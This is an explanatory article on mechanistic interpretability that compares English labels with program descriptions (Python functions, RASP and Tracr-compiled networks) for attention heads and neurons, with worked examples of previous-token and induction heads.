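# Describing the information-moving parts of neural networks with programs instead of English labels

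## What does it mean to describe part of a network with a program?

A program description of part of a neural network is code that takes the network's input and predicts what that part will do with it. The more common kind of description is an English label, a short phrase such as "French text" for what a part responds to or does. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but an automatic procedure determines its computations by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it strange that researchers know everything about a network's arithmetic and still struggle to understand its behaviour.

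English labels work well for parts of a language model that respond to a topic. Other parts pick out positions in a text and carry information from one to another, and a few lines of code may describe these more naturally. This is because of how a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, handles text.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention does not inherently account for word order (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so the model also needs a signal for each token's position.

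Each position then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, as the text passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every component reads from it and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the next token.

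A layer contains two kinds of component. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), made up of units called neurons, transforms each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head has two halves.

One half determines where the head reads. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, which encodes the kind of information to look for from that position. It also computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from every position $j$, which encodes the features of $j$ that queries are matched against. The dot product of a query and a key is large when they match. For each $i$, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the table of all these weights is the attention pattern. In models that predict the next token, a position can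 read only from itself and earlier positions.

The other half determines what the head carries over. Each position supplies a value $W_V x_j$; the head averages the values according to its attention pattern and writes the result back through an output matrix $W_O$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the whole head is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

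Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit and stress that they are separable. This separation causes an odd kind of mistake in their small models. A head that reads from "keep" to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it carries over the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at". A description of a head can therefore get one half right and leave out the other.

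### Detecting a concept and moving information

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports single neurons that activate almost exclusively on French text, a clear example of components that detect a concept. Ablating such a neuron (setting its activation to zero) raised the prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average in a model with 70 million parameters and barely affected other text. In a model a hundred times larger, the increase was only 0.2%. "French text" is a good but slightly loose label for this neuron, because it also fires on French names in non-French text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses this type of label, listing a neuron for "French connectors or conjunctions".

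Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that they treat as a single unit of meaning. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, using only a few directions for each.

An operational component is a part of a network that selects, aggregates, copies or shifts information rather than detecting a concept. Most of the examples are attention heads.

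*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that select items from a list according to a criterion. The researchers gave Llama-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a list of items followed by a request to find the fruit. At the last token, certain heads attended to the fruit. The researchers then inserted the query vector from that run into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle, and the attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. When they transplanted the queries of the whole group of heads, the model named the fitting item in 86% of cases for object categories, but in only 4% when the criterion was a rhyme. "Fruit" would be a poor label for such a head, because the head takes the category as an argument, much as a filter function in a program takes a condition.

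Aggregating looks different, for example when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, counts the characters since the last line break. The model can continue text of fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, which requires this count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced the count to a group of heads. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens, which gives a rough estimate of the line's length so far. These estimates are added together in the residual stream. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

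The standard example of copying is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified in small transformers. If token A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A now appears again, the head reads from B and makes B more likely as the next token. It does this even on repeated strings of random tokens, so the copying cannot depend on knowing which words usually go together. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token and contributes nothing. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink.

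The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which shifts information from every position to the next one. This leaves a record at B's position that A came just before it, and the induction head uses that record to find B.

### One head, three descriptions

The previous-token head is simple enough to describe in full, at least as regards where it reads. An English label for it might be:

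> Attends to the previous token.

Pseudocode breaks the same behaviour into steps:

```
for each position in the sequence:
    if there is a position just before it:
        read from that position
    otherwise:
        read from the position itself
```

And here it is as Python that runs as it stands:

```python
def previous_token_head(tokens):
    pattern = [[0.0] * len(tokens) for _ in tokens]
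    for i in range(len(tokens)):
        pattern[i][max(i - 1, 0)] = 1.0
    return pattern
```

For the sentence "The cat sat down", with each word as one token, the function returns this attention pattern. Each row is a position that reads, and each column is a position it can read from.

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
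| **down** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows how the formats differ. "The" has no previous token, and the English label doesn't specify what happens there. The pseudocode does, but "read from" could still mean all of the attention or most of it. The Python function gives a number for every cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would count the pseudocode as "runnable" under their lenient standard, which requires only that one could imagine formalising it until it ran on a computer. But a researcher can compare the Python function, unlike the pseudocode, with a real head on thousands of sentences without deciding anything further.

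Real heads are messier than any of the three versions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head places only around 60% of its attention on the previous token. It also reads from punctuation and line breaks, and other heads in its layer share the job of attending to the previous token. The Python function would overstate this head's attention to the previous token by about 0.4 in a typical row, and the first comparison would reveal the error. We would probably keep the English label, because "attends to the previous token" is still roughly true.

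The function also covers only half of the head. It returns an attention pattern and leaves open what the head carries over.

People can write program descriptions by hand, often in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrained a network during training so that it could be converted into an equivalent Python program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small transformers trained without such constraints, rewrite their weights as a RASP program and then search for a small part of it that is sufficient. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, give a language model examples of a head's attention and have it write a Python function that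 takes a sentence and returns an attention pattern, in much the same format as the function above. This function is only a hypothesis about the head until someone tests it, unlike the programs of Friedman, Wettig and Chen, which match their networks by construction.

### Faithful, checkable, readable

A faithful description matches both what a component does and how it does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, and the second explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. List filtering in Llama-70B shows why explanatory faithfulness is harder to achieve. The model uses the filter heads when the question comes after the list, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found that when the question comes first, it relies more on another method, in which it marks each item as matching or not while reading the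 list. One line of code that returns the fruit would give the right answer in both cases but describe the inner steps of at most one. The same objection applies even to `i - 1` in the function above, because the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied doesn't perform that subtraction. It rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between them, and the match is strongest at short distances.

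A description is checkable if someone can find out that it is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this falsifiability and requires an explanation to yield testable predictions. Luger and colleagues were able to check their description of one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not their description of another. The first head connects the two tokens of a year, so that "776" reads from "1". The examples they had looked at were consistent with a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year in a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only up to 1986. The rule was in plain English, but it was precise enough for the test to show it was wrong. The second head helps to select answers, and their best account was that it finds content the model has marked as relevant. They could not validate that account, which they attributed to the lack of a crisp enough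 hypothesis. Writing a description as code requires this kind of precision, which is optional in English.

A description is readable if a person can use it to predict what the component will do, a property researchers call simulatability. Nobody can predict a head's behavior by reading its trained weights, even though they are a perfectly faithful description of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability with two tasks. In one, people predicted a model's output on a new input. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted what the model would do after the input was changed. The study collected more than 2,100 responses, and people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them on the second task. A description that readers like may therefore still not help them predict the component. Newer studies often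 replace the person with a language model because human studies are hard to scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make its predictions without using the explanation.

Code can fail this test too. Friedman and colleagues trained a network that contains a previous-token head. The Python version of the head lists where each position reads from: position 4 reads from position 3, position 5 from position 4, and so on, but position 9 reads from position 0. A reader who skims the list and concludes "previous token" will predict the head correctly almost everywhere but get position 9 wrong.

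## What do English labels miss about components that move information?

Researchers used to label the parts of a network by hand, reading through examples and writing down what they had in common. A large model has far too many parts for this. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4, which labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Later work on English labels has largely followed their procedure. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

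1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record how strongly the neuron activates at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts with the strongest activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, only this description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

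The score is the correlation between the two,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the scoring texts. A perfect prediction gives 1 and an uninformed guess gives about 0. Neurons are silent on most text, so a random sample might contain no activations at all. The published scores therefore rest on ten texts per neuron, five that activate it strongly and five random ones.

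The scores were mostly low, averaging 0.147 in the layer the researchers studied most closely. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and calls most of these "not very interesting".

### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines mostly label sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, and many now show the explainer weaker examples as well as the strongest ones. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents from every level of activation, crops each around its most active token and brackets the tokens that matter. A small Gemini model then writes a label of at most 20 words. To test the label, the same model has to sort 50 documents by how strongly they activate the feature.

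Other scoring methods use simpler judgments than a number for each token. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a text with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label.

These scores are less reliable than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. For simulation scores on a small model, the random choice of examples explained 59% of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder less than 7%. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a simple rule could do well at fuzzing without using the label, because a public database had cropped its texts so that the most active token was nearly always in the middle. The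 rule, which answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, got 97.9% balanced accuracy on marks that Chen reconstructed from the pipeline's code, while the language models that read the labels got 83.8%. The labels still carry information. On text cut at random places, where the rule fails, one scorer's predictions correlated with the activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's.

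### Why a head doesn't fit the pipeline

All of these scores require a component to produce one number per token or per text, as a neuron or a feature does. On a text of 100 tokens, a neuron produces 100 numbers, but a single head's attention pattern has 5,050 entries, even excluding those where a position would read from a later one. The head also writes a whole vector at each position. Putting a head through the pipeline means reducing all this to a single number, which discards the information about which position read from which.

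Even for neurons, the examples that activate a unit most strongly show when it is active but not what its activity is for. OpenAI describes a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the top examples would look the same. This omission is minor when a component's job is to detect full stops, but a label for a component that counts or copies would leave out its main function.

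Few researchers have tried to label attention heads in English. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 works that describe parts of language models, and only two of them describe heads.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether English labels could predict when attention heads are active. They picked neurons that each promote one particular next token, such as "as", and called a head active on a prompt if its output raised the neuron's activation far more than most heads did. They gave GPT-4 prompts on which the head was active and prompts on which it wasn't, and asked it to write a label for the difference. GPT-4 then used the label to predict whether the head would be active on ten new prompts. The mean score was about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

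In their main example, the head was active on "available as early as" and "reach as high as", and inactive on "such as" and "so long as". GPT-4 labeled it "Phrases indicating an approximate point in time, a potential range", or a comparison with some speed or level. This label describes what the active texts are about, but the obvious difference between the two groups is that the active ones contain an earlier "as". Neo and colleagues also describe the pattern as "as", an adjective, and "as" again. The head may well find that earlier "as" and read from it, but the procedure can't confirm this because it never records where the head reads.

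In the other work, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) started from the weights, multiplying a head's value and output matrices by the model's token embeddings. This gives a score for every pair of tokens, which estimates how strongly the head promotes the second when it reads from the first. GPT-4o then took the tokens on which the head acts most strongly and looked for a pattern in their highest-scoring pairs. It found one for 62% of the heads in two models. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with it about whether there was a pattern.

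Labels of this kind can be very good. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that their method had matched to "country to capital" in Pythia 12B, an open model, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. But their method covers only the half of a head that determines what it carries over. It leaves out the query and key matrices, and they expect it to overlook features that depend on position, which are what define a previous-token head. Together, the two approaches can show when a head is active and what it writes, but not which positions it reads from.

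### What an analyst has to look at

A top example leaves out much of what researchers can see in HeadVis, the Anthropic tool that Luger and colleagues used to study the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis displays a head's attention pattern on many texts, the tokens that most often attend and are most often attended to, and plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs. For any pair of positions, it can also break down the match into the features responsible. Analysts inside Anthropic can enter their own sentences and see how the pattern changes.

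Most of this was needed even for the fairly simple head that connects the two tokens of a year. The same head also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to an earlier one. The queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours form separate clusters, so one head seems to be doing three different things. Someone who had seen only the first two behaviours might label the head "attends to the previous token", which would fit every example they had seen but be wrong for most ordinary text.

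A head in the middle layers is a better test of topic labels. The tokens that attend most strongly through it, and the tokens they attend to, are mostly places, with some people and teams, so a pipeline that collects top examples would probably label it "place names". The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (the average cosine similarity is −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to the keys of foreign ones (+0.01), so the foreign city gets the higher score. The label "place names" is accurate but omits that the head attends most to the city that doesn't belong.

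Luger and colleagues don't regard this as a full account of the head, and one of their examples is also a problem for programs. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attends strongly to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. Neither an English description nor a Python program could predict this from the word "a" alone.

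Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that there are other things top examples don't show, including rules by which a word suppresses an output.

### Five gaps in "attends to the previous token"

The label "previous-token head" at least describes the right operation, but it leaves out several details, and a program must specify at least some of them. Hayes and colleagues require each of their Python functions for GPT-2 to return the model's own tokens and a complete attention pattern, in which every row sums to 1 and no position attends to a later one.

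| Open point | Possible readings | Must runnable code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| First position | It reads from itself, from another position or from nothing | Yes |
| Split words | "Previous token" means the previous piece or the previous word | Yes |
| Weight | The head puts all, most or just the largest share of its attention there | Yes |
| What the head copies | The token itself, its position, or something an earlier layer wrote there | Only if the code models the output |
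| Ties | Two positions fit equally well, and the head reads from one or both | Only if the rule can pick out several positions |

For GPT-2, the required format determines where the first position reads from, because it only allows a weight of 1 on that same position. BERT reads in both directions, so its first position could read from anywhere, and the program's author would have to choose.

Words split into several tokens cause ambiguity more often. In "interpretability matters", the token before "matters" is "ability", but the word before it is "interpretability", which has two tokens. If the label refers to words, it leaves unclear whether the head reads from both tokens or only the last. A function that picks out the previous word must either divide the weight between the two tokens or choose one.

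The standard score for English labels, correlation, helps least with attention weights because it ignores scale. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly. Within any one row of the attention matrix, a simulator that predicts 1 for the previous token and 0 elsewhere still gets a perfect correlation.

### How wrong are the labels?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of the GPT-4 labels. English labels ought to suit neurons, and the paper samples 300 whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

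Their observational test treats a label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and nothing else. The neurons activated on only 64% of the test cases that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons activated (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher scores from GPT-4 didn't do better on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

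A label can score above 0.8 and still be this far off because the standard score includes only five random texts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

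In their second test, the researchers changed neurons' activations to check whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers took the neurons labelled as responding to years and replaced their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Across tasks on numbers, verb tenses, dates and capitals, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones, with a small advantage for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better, so relevant neurons existed, but the labels didn't identify them.

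Some of these errors come from writing a label after seeing only the strongest examples, rather than from using English, and a program written from the same examples could repeat them. The researchers also doubt that single neurons are the right thing to describe, and found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer.

Huang and colleagues' complaint about vagueness does concern English itself. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. Testing a label requires first deciding what it covers, and in this study another language model, GPT-3.5, usually decided. For labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly, the researchers wrote a small program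 instead. People could agree on a stricter kind of English, but Huang and colleagues reply that readers would need training to understand it and that a programming language might serve better.

### What English does well

A careful English sentence can fill most of the gaps in the table: "Each token after the first puts all its attention on the token immediately before it, counting pieces of words as tokens, and the first token attends to itself." This is as exact as the Python function for the same head, and easier to read. There are also forms between English and code, such as the structured labels that *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found to be about as accurate as free English. But English labels don't have to be this precise, and most of the ones GPT-4 wrote weren't.

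For some neurons, Bills and colleagues substituted an English description into a model's computations by replacing the real activations with those a simulator had predicted from the label. They then measured how much the model's output changed. Hayes and colleagues' objection that nobody can make such a substitution is therefore slightly too strong, though Atkinson and Feucht note that it took too many resources to do routinely. The method also tests the simulator along with the label, so a better simulator might compensate for a vague label, whereas a Python function gives the same pattern whoever runs it.

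English has a clear advantage over code when the operation depends on a concept. "A country attends to the city that isn't in it" is short and easy to understand, while a program needs a list of cities and their countries, or a trained model that can supply them. Another head that Luger and colleagues examined works like an induction head for rhymes. At "gleam" in a poem, it attends back to the line break after "dream", because it matches line endings by sound rather than by token. A program for this head would need a pronunciation dictionary.

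## How does RASP express selecting, aggregating, copying and shifting?

RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language for algorithms a transformer could carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it, designed so that people can work out how a transformer might solve a task without choosing any weights. Its restrictions come from the architecture. A program has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Information can move between positions only through a pair of operations that represent an attention head.

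### The operations

Every program starts from two sequences. `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` numbers its positions from 0. An element-wise operation, such as `indices + 1`, computes a new value at each position from the existing values at that position.

`select` takes a key and a query for every position, along with a comparison such as `==` or `<`. It returns a table of yes-or-no answers, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and averages the values selected in each row. If a row selects only one position, `aggregate` returns that value unchanged, which is how a program copies a token. If a row selects nothing, it returns a default value that the programmer can set. `selector_width` counts the positions that each row selects.

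| Operation | Result on "abbc" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a, b, b, c | Token information in the input vectors |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Position information in the input vectors |
| Element-wise, e.g. `indices + 1` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | MLP |
| `select` | A table with four rows and four columns | Attention pattern (queries and keys) |
| `aggregate` | One value per position | Averaging and carrying over (values) |
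| `selector_width` | One count per position | One or two heads, followed by an MLP |

`select` and `aggregate` correspond to the two halves of an attention head, so a RASP program describes both where a head reads from and what it carries over. A program also gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for a task. Each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than everything it depends on, and `aggregate` operations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selection table.

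### Four programs by hand

**Shift by one.** This program moves every token one position to the right:

```
previous = select(indices, indices - 1, ==);
shifted  = aggregate(previous, tokens, "-");
```

`select` takes the keys first and then the queries. On "abc" the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are −1, 0, 1, which gives this selection matrix:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
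| **b** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is "-ab". The row for "a" is empty because no position has the index −1, so `aggregate` fills in the default value "-". The Python function for a previous-token head instead made the first position read from itself, and it did not specify that the head carries over the token, as this program does.

To reverse a sequence, each position has to read from the position whose index is the sequence length minus the current position's index minus 1.

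```
opposite = length - indices - 1;
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==);
reversed = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

For "abc", `opposite` is 2, 1, 0:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reading off the selected tokens gives "cba". The program needs two layers because `length` isn't an input, so a separate head has to compute it first. In that head, every position attends evenly to the whole sequence and averages a value that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/3, which an MLP can turn into 3. In the matrix, "a" reads from "c", which comes later. RASP allows this because Weiss and colleagues designed it for transformers that read in both directions, as BERT does. A head in GPT-2 can't read from later tokens.

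**Histogram.** This program gives, for each token, the number of times it occurs in the input.

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist = selector_width(same);
```

On "abbc", each token selects every copy of itself:

| | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the rows gives 1, 2, 2, 1. But an attention head averages and can't add up, and the average of two ones is the same as the average of one. Weiss and colleagues solve this with a start marker, an extra token in front of every input. Each position attends to the marker as well as to the positions it selects, and the head averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If a row selects $w$ positions, the result is

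$$x = \frac{1}{1 + w}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1}{x} - 1 .$$

Each "b" attends to three positions, the start marker and the two "b"s. The head returns 1/3, and the MLP after it inverts this to 3 and subtracts 1 to get 2. Without a start marker, getting the same count requires a second head.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This takes two steps, and the first is the shift by one.

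```
shifted = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens, "-");
match   = select(shifted, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=);
next    = aggregate(match, tokens, "-");
```

On "abcab", `shifted` is "-abca", so each position holds the token before it. The second line compares the current token with these shifted tokens. The part after `and` restricts each position to itself and earlier positions, as in a model that predicts the next token.

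| | a | b | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is "---bc". The program predicts "b" at the second "a" and "c" at the second "b". The head matches on `shifted` but copies from `tokens`, so an English label such as "attends to earlier copies of the current token" is off by one position.

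The program fails when a token has occurred more than once before. In "abaca", the last "a" selects both "b" and "c", and the average of two tokens is meaningless. A real head would give some weight to each and make both more likely. Weiss and colleagues discuss an extra operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the selected position with the highest score, but it isn't part of the language.

### From a program to weights

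Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a program needs but didn't produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that produces them. Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out every value each variable can take. It turns each element-wise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. Then it assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

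To shift by one, Tracr stores each index as a vector with a 1 in that index's slot and 0 elsewhere. It sets the query and key weights so that a position scores 1 if its index is one less than that of the position attending to it, and 0 otherwise. The start marker, which Tracr requires, always scores 1/2. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100, so softmax receives 100 for the match, 50 for the marker and 0 for the rest. The match gets almost all of the attention, because the marker's share is only about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The first token has no match, so its attention goes to the marker. Tracr handles empty rows this way because softmax weights must add up to 1 in every row. The marker acts as an attention sink, and Lindner and colleagues point out that trained models sometimes show similar behaviour.

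Tracr accepts almost all of RASP, with a few restrictions. For example, the induction program combines two selections with `and`, which Tracr doesn't allow. But Tracr has a setting that hides later positions automatically, so the program doesn't need the `and`.

The main purpose of compiled networks is to test interpretability methods. Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary trained network, so a method can return a wrong one without anyone noticing. With a compiled network, researchers can compare the method's answer with the program the network was compiled from.

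*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used networks with known programs to compare methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that a network uses for a task. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. On 16 networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

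Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so a method could do well on it and still fail on a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained these networks to follow the compiled programs, instead of taking them straight from Tracr. During training, they replaced some of a network's activations with those from another input and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's output after the same replacement. They also penalised it if replacing activations outside the circuit changed the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network.

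Researchers still use this approach. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to recognise circuits and tested it on 16 cases of this kind. Its median score was 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it. They note that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. The test networks are small and each does only one task, so Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

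At first, it was hard to produce enough programs. In *TracrBench*, GPT-4-turbo wrote correct RASP programs for only 57 of 101 test tasks, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) wrote the rest by hand.

### Why yes-or-no selection fits softmax poorly

A RASP selector divides attention equally among the positions it selects and gives none to the others. Researchers describe attention that reads only from selected positions as hard attention. Softmax attention never gives a position exactly zero, which matters more as the input gets longer. Suppose that one position out of $n$ matches and its score is 5 higher than all the others. Its share of the attention is

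$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-5}},$$

which is 0.94 for 10 tokens but only 0.13 for 1,000. Tracr's factor of 100 makes the gap so large that this doesn't matter at any realistic length, but trained heads don't usually have gaps of that size.

Real attention heads also consistently give positions unequal weights. A single RASP selector can give the previous token all of the attention, or half if it also selects one other position, but not the roughly 60% that Bushnaq and colleagues measured in a real head.

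In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) object to two more of RASP's assumptions. RASP lets a selector use any comparison between a key and a query, while a real attention head has only their dot product. RASP also lets an element-wise operation be any computable function, which is far more than an MLP of limited size can compute exactly.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), however, argue in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that hard attention may be more realistic than it looks. First, trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Second, a softmax transformer with hand-chosen weights can solve parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, but transformers don't learn to do this in practice. Hard-attention transformers, which read from exactly one position,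 can't solve parity at all, so in this respect they are closer to trained transformers.

### Five dialects

Several groups have changed RASP to suit a particular purpose. Their dialects differ mainly in which kind of attention they assume.

| Dialect | Attention | What it can count | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | Yes-or-no, averaged over all selected positions | Selected positions, without limit | Writing algorithms by hand and estimating how many layers and heads they need |
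| RASP-L | Yes-or-no, earlier positions only, with average, minimum or maximum | Selected positions, within 8-bit integers | Predicting length generalization |
| B-RASP | One position, the leftmost or rightmost match | Nothing beyond a limit built into the program | Proving what hard-attention transformers can recognise |
| C-RASP | Even attention over all positions so far | Positions so far that meet a condition | Proving what softmax transformers can compute |
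| D-RASP | Softmax | Fractions of positions, from weighted averages | Decompiling trained transformers |

Yang, Chiang and Angluin's B-RASP allows only true and false as values. It can shift by one without indices, because the previous position is the rightmost one before the current position. The same rule solves the induction program's problem with "abaca", since reading from the rightmost match gives "c". But B-RASP can't keep a running total, so it can check brackets nested at most two deep but not brackets nested to arbitrary depth. It also can't tell whether a string of a's has an even length.

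C-RASP, by contrast, combines information across positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. To check that brackets of one type are balanced, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the two totals are equal. In "())(" the totals are equal, but by the third position there have been one opening and two closing brackets, so the program rejects it.

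Counting suits softmax well. A head that gives every position the same score spreads its attention evenly, and its output is a count divided by the number of positions. No score has to stand out from the others, so the problem with long inputs doesn't arise. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a softmax transformer that works for inputs of any length. But C-RASP has no operation for copying a value from one chosen position, which is what previous-token and induction heads do.

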